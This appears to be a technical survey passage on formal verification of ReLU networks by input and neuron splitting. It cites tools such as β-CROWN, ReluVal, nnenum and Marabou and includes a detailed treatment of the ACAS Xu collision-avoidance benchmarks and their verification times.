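Bunel and colleagues ran each method on a single processor core, with a limit of two hours per property in most tests. On a small six-input network that predicts vehicle collisions, most methods solved nearly all 500 properties within about ten seconds. On the five-input ACAS Xu networks, their best input-splitting method solved 98.4% of 188 properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours.

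The same method did badly on a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 1,226 ReLU neurons. The researchers tested it on easy properties, which a general-purpose integer programming solver could settle within 100 seconds. It solved some but fell far behind that solver.

In another experiment, the researchers varied one feature of a small network at a time. Almost every method slowed down as the number of inputs rose from 5 to 784, as layers got wider, and as margins got smaller. The researchers advise caution because this set contained only 27 networks.

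Input splitting can still be slow when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built networks with 5, 10 or 25 inputs in which the neurons of a layer respond in nearly the same way. Input splitting was the slowest approach on these networks, even though they had at most 25 neurons per layer.

This kind of search has become much faster since then. On the ACAS Xu problems in the table above, the verifier without clipping handled about 25,000 boxes per second, roughly 46,000 times the rate Bunel and colleagues reported for their best method on ACAS Xu networks. The comparison is loose because the bounds and the hardware differ, but it shows how little speed helps in high dimensions. A factor of 46,000 is between 2^15 and 2^16, so it allows 15 more halvings, which is enough to cut each of five inputs three more times but only 15 of 784 pixels once more.

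Input splitting suits control problems because the state of a machine often consists of a few numbers. One competition benchmark, cersyve, consists of neural certificates, which are networks that assign a number to each state of a system. If the numbers satisfy certain conditions everywhere in a region, the controlled system provably behaves safely there. The proof therefore has to cover the whole region, rather than a tiny box around one state as in local robustness. Kaulen and colleagues list two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters for these problems.

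Another benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns Lyapunov stability. A Lyapunov function V assigns a positive number to every state except the target, where it is zero. If each step of the system lowers V, the system moves towards the target. The benchmark's networks combine a controller, a function V and a small network that approximates the motion of a drone in a vertical plane. They have six inputs and 275 parameters, compared with 13,000 parameters for an ACAS Xu network. Each property covers a ring of states on which V lies between two values. The ring excludes states next to the target, where V can barely decrease and the margin shrinks to zero.

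The α,β-CROWN team told the competition organisers that clipping more than halved both the size of the search and the running time when verifying Lyapunov functions.

*Clip-and-Verify* also reports results for harder drone problems with six state variables. The input box is large, with the first variable ranging from −12 to 12 and the last from −88.8 to 88.8. In the first problem, the property concerns only a thin shell of states, with V between 0.2 and 0.20001, that the verifier has to find within this box. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days. With relaxed clipping it finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion boxes, and with complete clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. Only complete clipping solved a variant with a larger region of stable states in time, taking 29 hours and about 1.5 billion boxes.

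The drone problem has only one more input than ACAS Xu, which is not enough to explain the difference in box counts. With complete clipping, a typical ACAS Xu property took 6,400 boxes, equivalent to about six pieces for each of five inputs. At six pieces per input, six inputs would take fewer than 50,000 boxes. The drone problem took 1.1 billion, equivalent to about 32 pieces per input, so most of the extra work comes from splitting each input into more pieces.

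## How does neuron splitting work, and what does its cost depend on?

Neuron splitting divides the possible states of the neurons and leaves the input box whole. The number of subproblems therefore depends on the unstable neurons, meaning those whose computed bounds allow both states, and not directly on the number of inputs.

### The algorithm

To prove that an output never exceeds a limit, the verifier keeps a list of subproblems. Each consists of the whole input region and a set of decisions such as "h1 is active". The list starts with a single subproblem that has no decisions, and the verifier repeats these steps:

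1. Take a subproblem and bound every neuron and the output, using the decisions made so far.
2. If the output bound does not exceed the limit, or if no input in the region fits the decisions, drop the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the bound is largest. If the real output breaks the limit, stop and report a counterexample.
4. If it doesn't, pick an unstable neuron and add two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive.

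Splitting a neuron creates two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and h = z, the other with z ≤ 0 and h = 0. In each case, a straight line replaces the neuron's triangle relaxation, so the neuron no longer adds relaxation error. The condition on z also adds a linear constraint on the inputs, which can tighten the bounds of other neurons and sometimes fix their states too.

The subproblems form a binary tree whose leaves are the dropped subproblems. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 subproblems that the verifier had to split, so the whole proof takes 2L − 1 bounds, one per subproblem.

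Some early tools delay splitting as long as possible. Bunel and colleagues describe how Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, keeps a tentative value for every neuron, repairs values that violate a ReLU, and splits a neuron only after repairing it too many times.

### Three leaves for the small network

On the full square, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. Suppose the verifier splits h1 first. If h1 is inactive, only h2 contributes, and y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. If h1 is active, it equals x1 + x2, but h2 is still relaxed, so the bound is y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This bound reaches 3 at x1 = x2 = 1, so the verifier has to split h2 as well.

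| Decisions | Bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | split h1 |
| h1 inactive | 2 | drop |
| h1 active | 3 | split h2 |
| h1 active, h2 active | 2 | drop |
| h1 active, h2 inactive | 2 | drop |

The proof has three leaves and requires five bounds. The network has four activation patterns, but one bound covers both patterns in which h1 is inactive. All three leaves have a bound of exactly 2, so the same tree also proves y ≤ 2. Input splitting with interval arithmetic cannot prove this, no matter how many cuts it makes.

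### Many copies

The total output of the k independent copies from the previous section must be at most 2k + 0.5. A copy is settled if the decisions about it match one of the three leaves above. A settled copy adds 2 to the bound and an unsettled one adds 3, so a single unsettled copy raises the bound to at least 2k + 1, which is too high. Every copy must therefore be settled at every leaf. Each copy can be settled in three ways, so the tree has 3^k leaves. Five copies need 243 leaves, compared with 3.2 million boxes for input splitting, and ten copies need 59,049 leaves.

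Any order of splits needs at least 3^k leaves. There are 3^k activation patterns in which each copy has at least one active neuron. If two of these patterns shared a leaf, some copy in that leaf would be unsettled, so each pattern needs its own leaf.

A verifier that detected that the copies were independent could prove a limit of 2 for each separately, using 3k leaves in total, so the exponential growth comes from the method rather than the problem.

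A better relaxation also removes the growth. On the square, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, and adding this one joint constraint per copy proves the property without any splits. No relaxation that treats each neuron separately can express this constraint. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) combines joint constraints on groups of neurons with neuron splitting. Each bound takes more computation, but the search needs far fewer subproblems. The paper reports improvements of up to 28% in certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the verifier can prove the classifier correct and robust.

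The number of leaves also depends on the margin. If the limit is 2.5k, the margin grows with the number of copies, k, and a subproblem closes once half of the copies are settled. About 3^(k/2) leaves are then enough, so ten copies need about 243 instead of 59,049.

### Unstable neurons and the size of the tree

Once the verifier has decided the state of every unstable neuron, the network is affine and the bound is exact. So each path in the tree has at most u splits, where u is the number of unstable neurons at the start, and the tree has at most 2^u leaves. This limit is the same for 5 inputs and for 150,000, which is why neuron splitting suits networks that take images.

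For networks with few inputs, the limit of 2^u leaves can be far too high. Suppose the verifier drops every subproblem that contains no inputs, and let R be the number of activation patterns that occur. At each depth of the tree, at most R subproblems contain any inputs, and each empty leaf has a non-empty sibling, so the tree has at most R(u + 1) leaves. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 50 unstable neurons has at most 1,276 patterns, so its tree has at most about 65,000 leaves instead of 2^50.

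Network size affects the running time in two ways. The first is the time each bounding pass takes. In a network with ℓ layers of n neurons, the verifier bounds a neuron by carrying its weighted sum back to the inputs layer by layer, and each step takes about n² multiplications. Bounding every neuron takes about ℓ²n³/2 multiplications, so doubling the width multiplies the time by at most eight. Solving linear programs is slower, but the time grows in a similar way. In tests by Bunel and colleagues, one linear program took 0.17 seconds on an image network with 1,226 ReLU neurons and more than 2 seconds on a version with 4,804.

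Second, the number of passes can double with each extra unstable neuron. Total neuron count is a poor guide to the number of passes. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the search trees of the verifier α,β-CROWN on five image classifiers. The tree size was 2,535 for a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons in four layers and 877 for one with 6,244 neurons.

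Each split also helps less when a network has more unstable neurons, as Ferrari and colleagues point out. If 1,000 unstable neurons contributed equally to the error of a bound, removing a tenth of the error would take 100 splits on every path, and the tree would have 2^100 leaves. Searches succeed on large networks because some neurons usually contribute far more than others.

Input dimension still matters because it influences how many neurons are unstable. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights of magnitude about 0.05, and the property lets each input change by up to 0.1. With 5 inputs, the weighted sum can move by at most about 0.025 from its central value, so few neurons can change state. With 784 inputs, it can move by up to about 3.9. Widening the range of each input also lets the sum move further. In both cases, the looser bounds make more neurons unstable in later layers.

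### Putting decisions into bound propagation

A linear program can include a subproblem's decisions as constraints, since each one is a linear condition. But a search with millions of subproblems needs a faster method. Plain bound propagation is fast but uses only part of each decision. It replaces the triangle with a line, but does not restrict the inputs to those that satisfy the decision's condition, z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0.

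β-CROWN, a method from 2021, recovers the missing part with Lagrange multipliers. Suppose the small network had a third hidden neuron with weighted sum x1 + x2/2. On the square, its upper limit is 1.5. In the subproblem where h1 is inactive, every allowed input satisfies x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Subtracting β(x1 + x2) for any β ≥ 0 therefore never lowers the value at an allowed input, so

x1 + x2/2 ≤ x1 + x2/2 − β(x1 + x2).

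Setting β = ½ makes the right-hand side x1/2, which lowers the limit from 1.5 to 0.5. The new limit is the true maximum in the subproblem, reached at x1 = 1, x2 = −1.

As the verifier carries the output's linear bound backwards through the network, it does the same for every split neuron in every layer. It adds βz if it assumes the neuron is active and subtracts βz if it assumes the neuron is inactive, with a separate multiplier β for each neuron. (These signs are for an upper bound and reverse for a lower one.) Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can improve them with a few steps of gradient descent and stop at any time. With the best multipliers, the bound equals the one from the linear program with the same triangles. The calculation consists of matrix products, so a graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once.

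### Choosing which neuron to split

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, show how much the first choice matters with a network that computes

y = −ReLU(2·x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

for x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. The question is whether y can be −0.5 or less. If the verifier splits the first neuron, its inactive case forces x1 ≤ 0. The second neuron must then be inactive too, y is 0, and half of the tree closes at once. If the verifier splits the second neuron first, the state of the first remains open in both halves.

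Bunel and colleagues introduced a rule that estimates how much each split would tighten the output bound. The main term in this estimate is the height of the neuron's triangle at z = 0, which is −ul/(u − l), multiplied by the neuron's weight in the output bound. A neuron whose range is −2 to 2 has a height of 1, while one whose range is −0.1 to 2 has a height of about 0.1, so the first gets a higher score if their weights are equal. A single backward pass gives the scores for all neurons, whereas computing the bounds for both cases of each neuron would take up to two passes per neuron.

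Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which neuron to split. The program first imitated existing rules, then improved by trial and error. Each split carried a penalty that grew with the number of further splits needed below it. They added the program to the verifier Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu properties, after training on about 5% of the queries.

| Splitting rule | Timeouts, 170 safety queries | Average time | Timeouts, 2,970 robustness queries | Average time |
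|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 23 | 693 s | 122 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 27 | 771 s | 144 | 349 s |
| Rule of Bunel and colleagues | 25 | 776 s | 176 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-impact | 63 | 1,347 s | 563 | 750 s |

The polarity rule favours neurons whose range is balanced around zero, and the pseudo-impact rule favours those whose earlier splits had the most effect. The learned rule was only 6% to 10% faster than the best fixed rule, but the best fixed rule was about twice as fast as the worst.

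Other methods keep the splitting rule and change how the verifier moves through the tree. Ren and colleagues split several neurons at once and skip the bounds in between. Suppose the bound misses the limit by 1.0 at the root and by 0.6 after four splits. At that rate, the gap would close after ten splits, so their program jumps to the tenth and then searches back for the exact point where the subproblem closes. This reduced the average running time by 17% to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, although the worst cases took up to 17% longer. A tree with L leaves needs 2L − 1 bounds, so even a method that computed bounds only at the leaves of the same tree would save less than half of them.

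As in input splitting, the order in which the verifier visits subproblems matters mainly when the property is false. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a program that starts with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how many splits each already has and how far its bound violates the limit. The paper reports speedups of up to 25 times on networks for handwritten digits and 80 times on networks for small colour photographs, mostly on false properties. In the tests by Ren and colleagues on 500 problems, Oliva found more counterexamples than α,β-CROWN (44 against 7) but proved fewer properties (284 against 364).

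### Learning from closed subproblems

When a verifier closes a subproblem, it proves that a certain combination of neuron states cannot occur in a counterexample. An ordinary search does not share this information between branches, but a verifier can use it elsewhere in the tree.

In *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) turn these facts into cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten a relaxation without excluding any real solution. Each unstable neuron has an indicator a, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. In the small network, the leaf "h1 active, h2 inactive" rules out a1 = 1 together with a2 = 0, which gives the constraint a1 − a2 ≤ 0.

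This constraint doesn't help in the tree that produced it, because every other branch differs in at least one of the two decisions and so already satisfies it. Zhou and colleagues therefore try to shorten each combination by removing decisions that contributed little to the bound and checking that the subproblem still closes. In the example, "h2 inactive" alone gives y ≤ 2, so the verifier can drop the decision about h1. The shorter constraint, a2 = 1, is useful everywhere. Together with a1 = 1 from the first leaf, it leaves only the case y = 2·x1. Before the main search, the verifier also grows several small trees with different first splits, because a constraint from one tree can help in another.

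On one classifier of small colour photographs, β-CROWN needed 63,810 subproblems on average for the harder properties. Adding cutting planes from a general integer programming solver reduced this to 28,559, and adding the new cutting planes as well reduced it to 9,903. The average time per property fell much less, from 5.2 to 4.3 seconds. On another network, the average number of subproblems rose from 1,566 to 10,060, though the verifier also proved more properties. On networks with 14 to 32 million parameters, the general solver produced no cutting planes before time ran out, whereas the new method found over a hundred per property.

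SAT solvers and verifiers such as NeuralSAT store the same facts as conflicts, which are lists of decisions that cannot all hold. A conflict takes effect only when the search has decided nearly all the neurons on its list, while a cutting plane can tighten the bound even in subproblems where none of them has been split. Conflicts alone do not remove the 3^k growth for the independent copies, because each of the 3^k patterns described earlier needs its own conflict.

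Conflicts can also help with later questions about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a conflict stays valid if the new question covers a smaller input region and the same or a smaller set of forbidden outputs. In the small network, if no input in the whole square breaks the limit with h1 inactive, then no input in any part of the square does either.

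They tested this in Marabou on three tasks with many related questions. The first was to find the largest change to an image that leaves a digit classifier's answer the same, which takes a series of questions about boxes of different sizes. Reusing conflicts cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds, a 1.35x speedup. The second was a spacecraft docking problem with four state variables, which combined both kinds of splitting. Whenever the verifier ran out of time on a box, it cut the box in half and passed the conflicts on to both halves. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a 1.92x speedup, with an average of only eight conflicts per problem. The third was to find a small set of input features that is enough to determine a traffic sign classifier's answer. Reusing conflicts barely changed the average size of the final set, which was 844 features instead of 849, but the program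 tended to reach smaller sets sooner.

### Comparing the two methods

Bunel and colleagues made the first broad comparison of input and neuron splitting, using hardware and bounds that are now outdated. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, the two methods performed about the same when both used the same tight bounds and simple splitting rules. Their best input-splitting method did better mainly because it chose better splits.

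Neuron splitting worked best on image networks, but only in one form, which used loose bounds that are quick to compute and the scoring rule described above. This method clearly beat an integer programming solver on the network with 4,804 neurons. On the smaller network, it beat the solver on easy properties but fell slightly behind on the hardest, possibly because its scores become less accurate after many splits. Planet, Reluplex and Neurify also split neurons, but they timed out every time on the easy properties where input splitting fell far behind the solver. So did a method that recomputed the tightest bounds for every neuron after each split.

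The scoring rule assumes that splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged. This is wrong for the specially built networks with near-identical neurons on which input splitting was slowest. The rule also did poorly on these networks, and the integer programming solver was the best method.

### Changing the network instead of the verifier

Two networks that compute exactly the same function can take very different amounts of time to verify. ReluSplitter is a tool that exploits this to produce hard test cases. It rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. One way to do so uses an identity that holds for every z and every fixed number t:

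z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

If z is the weighted sum of a stable neuron and t lies strictly between z's lower and upper limits, both new neurons are unstable.

On the box where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, both neurons of the small network are active, so y = 2·x1 and a single bound proves y ≤ 2.1. Rewriting each weighted sum with t = 1, and adding a layer that recombines the two parts, keeps the function the same but gives the network four unstable neurons on this box instead of none. The triangle relaxation then gives 2.375 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, which is above 2.1, so the verifier has to split. Splitting on one of the two pairs still leaves a bound of about 2.19 in both cases, so the proof needs four leaves instead of one.

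Training can push in the other direction. In 2019, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues added a penalty for unstable neurons to the usual training objective. For a neuron with limits l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u).

If l and u have opposite signs and are not small, their product is well below zero and the penalty is close to 1. For example, a range of −2 to 2 gives 0.995. If both limits have the same sign, the penalty is negative, and a range of 0.5 to 2 gives −0.96. Training therefore moves neurons towards ranges that do not contain zero, for the size of input change the verifier will later have to cover.

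Training networks to have many zero weights was enough alone to make some previously infeasible verification problems solvable. Adding the penalty on unstable neurons then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. Too strong a penalty can reduce accuracy, because a network with no unstable neurons in a region is affine there.

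## Why can the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks be checked over large input regions?

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons each, and some of the properties checked on them hold with a wide margin. Verifiers can therefore cover regions in which speeds and directions vary greatly. Checking a single property could take days in 2017, but in the 2025 competition three tools settled every standard problem in under two minutes per problem. These results apply to single decisions by the networks, and do not show that an aircraft avoids a collision when it follows a series of them.

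### A lookup table compressed into 45 networks

Aviation authorities intend the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems to replace the one large airliners carry today. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, issues turn advisories. Its developers first computed a score for each possible advisory at every point on a grid of encounters and stored the scores in a lookup table. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, put the grid at 120 million points. With five advisories per point, the table holds 600 million scores, or about 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers.

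Seven quantities describe an encounter, and five of them are inputs to the networks:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The other two variables are the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory. The developers allowed nine values for the time and five for the advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Together the networks take up less than 3 MB.

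Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

The networks only approximate the table, so they may give bad advice where the table does not. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out errors between the tested points.

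### What the properties require

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its input ranges are:

- distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- intruder's direction within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- intruder's heading within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and intruder's speed at least 960

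For every such input, the network must not choose "clear of conflict".

Property 1 covers a distant, much slower intruder. The intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Both angles can take any value. The property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500.

Property 7 has the largest region because it lets all five inputs vary over their full ranges. It requires that one of the networks, used when the aircraft are 100 seconds from losing vertical separation, never advises a strong turn.

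### From days to seconds

In 2017, Katz and colleagues gave five general-purpose solvers eight simple queries about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours per query. The best solver, Gurobi, solved three, and two others solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each.

The ten properties were much harder. Reluplex took about five minutes per network for property 4, nearly three hours per network for property 1, and 50 hours for property 6, which involves one network. It did not finish property 7, or property 1 on four networks. The completed runs took about ten days in total.

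In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) presented ReluVal, which splits the input box instead of the neurons. They report an average speedup of 200 times over Reluplex, with results ranging from no real gain on property 2 to more than 4,700 times on property 6.

nnenum, which Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, improved and timed, takes a third approach. Like the program of Yang and colleagues, it cuts the input set neuron by neuron until each piece has a single activation pattern, which amounts to listing the linear regions. It was the first program to settle properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks in under ten minutes per problem, and it did so on a laptop.

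The table gives times for the six properties that each concern a single network. The share of the input space is the volume of the property's region divided by the volume of property 7's region.

| Property | Required advice | Share of input space | Holds? | Reluplex | ReluVal | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | near intruder on the left: strong right | 6 × 10^−9 | yes | 19,355 s | 217 s | 13 s |
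| 6 | distant intruder: clear of conflict | 5 × 10^−4 | yes | 180,288 s | 47 s | 143 s |
| 7 | large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | no | unfinished | 9,240 s | 5,948 s |
| 8 | large vertical separation, after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 × 10^−3 | no | 40,102 s | 40 s | 0.7 s |
| 9 | near intruder, after weak right: strong left | 3 × 10^−8 | yes | 99,634 s | 15,640 s | 88 s |
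| 10 | distant intruder: clear of conflict | 3 × 10^−5 | yes | 19,944 s | 11 s | 12 s |

These times come from different papers and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. For example, ReluVal took 14,603 seconds to check property 1 on all 45 networks in its developers' tests, but 467 seconds when Yang and colleagues ran it two years later.

The 2025 competition combined the ten properties into 186 problems, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Kaulen and colleagues report that nnenum, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN solved all 186. PyRAT solved 185 and CORA 183. The sampling tool SobolBox solved 161 and gave one wrong answer, and NNV solved 110. The three tools that solved every problem used different methods. NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor, while nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors. In the clipping experiments described earlier, α,β-CROWN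 took about 150 seconds for the whole benchmark.

The ACAS Xu benchmark no longer distinguishes the best tools from one another. ReluSplitter's developers consider many standard problems too easy or too hard, and they use ACAS Xu networks to create harder ones.

In 47 of the 186 problems, the tools found a counterexample instead of proving the property. Some of these violations were to be expected, because Katz and colleagues stated properties 2, 3 and 4 only for some of the networks, whereas the benchmark checks them on all 45. They also judged most violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real error, because the network disagreed with the table on that input. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy.

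### Few inputs, tight bounds and wide margins

Having only five inputs helps every method. For example, it keeps the number of boxes manageable when a method splits the input region. Several properties also restrict one input to a very narrow range or a single value. Property 5 limits the intruder's heading to a range of 0.005 radians, and property 4 fixes it.

In nnenum, the number of network inputs determines how many variables each linear program has. The tool describes every set by the part of the input region it came from and the affine function that maps this part to the current layer. To find out whether a neuron can switch between active and inactive within a set, it solves a linear program over the original inputs. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so each linear program has five variables, whichever layer the neuron is in. For a classifier of small digit images, each would have 784.

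With few inputs, fixing a few neurons as active or inactive also determines the state of most others. Katz and colleagues often saw all remaining neurons become fixed after Reluplex split about 10% of the neurons. The deepest chain of splits averaged 21 to 69 of the 300 neurons, depending on the property. Each split adds linear conditions on the inputs. In five dimensions, a few dozen splits can leave only a small piece of the region, where few other neurons can switch state. With 784 inputs, the same number of conditions would leave most directions free.

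Each step is quick because one run of an ACAS Xu network takes only about 13,000 multiplications, but the quality of the bounds matters more. ReluVal keeps a formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs where possible, instead of only a lower and an upper limit. For the small network from the earlier sections, on the box where x1 runs from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, interval arithmetic gives h1 ≤ 1.25 and h2 ≤ 1.25, so y ≤ 2.5. Both neurons are active there, so the formulas add up to y = 2·x1, which gives the exact upper bound of 2. If a neuron can switch inside the box, ReluVal uses only the two limits for it and relies on further cuts.

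Wang and colleagues found that these formulas reduced the average depth of the splitting tree by 49% and the running time by 99.99%, compared with plain interval arithmetic. Time fell so much more than depth because each extra level can double the number of boxes. Cutting the input with the most influence on the output, instead of taking the inputs in turn, reduced the depth by only 11% but the time by 96%. A third technique reduced the time by about 17%. If the output only rises or only falls as one input increases across a box, ReluVal checks the two end values of that input instead of cutting it.

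Properties 1 and 2 use the same input box, so comparing them shows how much the margin between the outputs and the limit matters. Property 1 limits the score for "clear of conflict" to 1,500, while property 2 requires only that this score is not the highest of the five. ReluVal took about 325 seconds per network for property 1 and about 3,450 for property 2. Bak and colleagues report that on one network the score in property 1 never reaches 1, so even a very loose bound proves the property. Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, was the fastest tool on property 1 for every network. nnenum did not benefit from the margin, because its exact mode visits every activation pattern regardless.

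They also find property 1 strange, because the system chooses an advisory by comparing scores, so the value of one score on its own does not determine the advisory.

On harder properties, listing patterns can be faster than bounding. The region of property 9 is tiny, but nnenum found 338,600 patterns in it and finished in 88 seconds, compared with 393 for Neurify. The older tool NNV explored the same patterns in 12,576 seconds, so better programming and faster tests made the search about 140 times faster. For one of these tests, nnenum stores an example input with each set. If a neuron is active on that input, nnenum only has to check whether it can also be inactive, which takes one linear program instead of two.

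As the table shows, the size of a region is a poor guide to the time it takes when the networks and locations differ. Property 9 covers a region about a thousand times smaller than that of property 10, but ReluVal needed 1,400 times as long for it. Around a fixed point, though, larger regions do take longer. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to test whether the advice stays the same when every input can change by up to δ. At the slowest of their five points, the advice never changed, and the time rose steeply with δ:

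| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 s | 221 s | 1,331 s | 4,344 s | 14,560 s |

Making the box ten times wider in each of the five directions increased its volume 100,000 times and the running time about 2,400 times.

### Rounding errors

Computers usually round numbers when they verify a network, as they do when they run one. Reluplex used ordinary double-precision arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10^−6. Katz and colleagues state that this procedure increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

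Wang and colleagues found that Reluplex had reported counterexamples to property 2 on two networks that have none. Tiny rounding errors can matter because later weights magnify them. If a program rounds a bound of 0.00000002 to zero, multiplying it by a weight of 1,000 in the next layer gives zero instead of 0.00002. ReluVal avoids this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which can loosen the bounds but never makes them wrong.

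In 2025 the competition organisers met a related problem for the first time, when some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another because the hardware rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition twice. The strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it also violated the property on the organisers' machine, and the lenient scoring allowed a tolerance of 10^−6.

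The choice reversed the order of NNV and nnenum, which came fifth and sixth under strict scoring. Accepting more counterexamples also contradicted more claimed proofs, which raised SobolBox's count of wrong answers from 55 to 437. These figures cover the whole competition, not just ACAS Xu.

In some cases, the worst output lies so close to the limit that the verifier's answer depends on how the computer rounds. A proof with a margin much larger than the rounding error avoids this, so wide margins make proofs more reliable as well as quicker to find.

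### Running the network on every grid point

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, avoid both the search and the rounding problem by changing the controller slightly so that it rounds each input to the nearest value on a fixed grid before running the network. The network then receives only a finite number of different inputs, and a verifier can run it on all of them.

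They use the grid of a lookup table:

| Input | Grid values |
|---|---|
| Distance | 32 |
| Direction of the intruder | 41 |
| Heading of the intruder | 41 |
| Own speed | 4 |
| Intruder's speed | 4 |

Rounding the inputs to a grid leaves 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 possible inputs. To verify a property, the program runs the network on each grid point that an input in the property's region can round to, then checks the outputs. These points can lie slightly outside the region. For example, the directions on the grid are 0.157 radians apart, so a direction of −0.4 rounds to −0.471. Running the network once on the whole grid is enough to check any number of properties.

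This method avoids floating-point error because it runs the program that the aircraft will use instead of approximating the network. The outputs it checks therefore already include any rounding in that program. The guarantee holds only for that program, so the check must run on the aircraft's own computer or an accurate simulation of it.

The developers of the original networks told Jia and Rinard that they could not release the training data for regulatory reasons. Jia and Rinard therefore trained two networks of their own with open-source software and compared their method with ReluVal on property 9.

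| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 of 50 neurons | 7 of 100 neurons |
| Same advice as the lookup table | 96.9% of grid points | 98.5% of grid points |
| ReluVal, property 9 | 0.622 s | 171 s |
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The larger network has about six times as many weights as the smaller one. ReluVal took 275 times as long on it, but running the network on every grid point took only 2.3 times as long. Enumeration time depends on the number of grid points and the time per run, so it grows only in proportion to network size. At the speed measured for the smaller network on one processor core, running all 120 million points of the original table through the original networks would take about a minute.

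Like input splitting, the method depends on having few inputs. It also makes the controller coarser, because the network treats all values that round to the same grid point alike. On this grid, the angles are 9 degrees apart and the speeds 50 feet per second apart. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable for ACAS Xu because simulations have shown that taking the nearest entry of the lookup table gives effective advice. They recommend the method only where a coarse grid is accurate enough for the task.

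### Single decisions and whole flights

Each of the ten properties constrains one output of one network, and such a constraint can guarantee little. In property 3, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second could not separate them in that time. The property is still useful as a check that the network behaves sensibly, and Jia and Rinard describe the whole set as a sanity check.

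ACAS Xu is meant to prevent near midair collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. To prove that the networks prevent them, a verifier has to follow the aircraft through a series of advisories. This is a control loop like those described earlier, except that each advisory also helps determine which of the 45 networks runs next. The aircraft's motion makes the proof harder still, because distance and direction are not linear functions of the aircraft's positions.

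Manzanas Lopez and colleagues built ten test encounters. In one, two aircraft fly straight at each other from 120,000 feet apart, each at 600 feet per second, so they would collide after 100 seconds. NNV starts from a set of possible positions. For every two seconds of flight, it computes a set containing every position the aircraft could reach, checks that none is within 500 feet of the intruder, and finds every advisory the network could issue. If several advisories are possible, it follows each one separately.

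NNV found all ten encounters safe, but only for limited sets of starting positions. To save computation, the researchers started each analysis later in the encounter, at a point where simulations showed that the system would still advise "clear of conflict" for at least two more steps, and let the aircraft's position vary around that point. In the encounter where the intruder chases from behind, varying the position in both directions made the sets split so often that NNV ran out of memory, so they varied it in only one direction.

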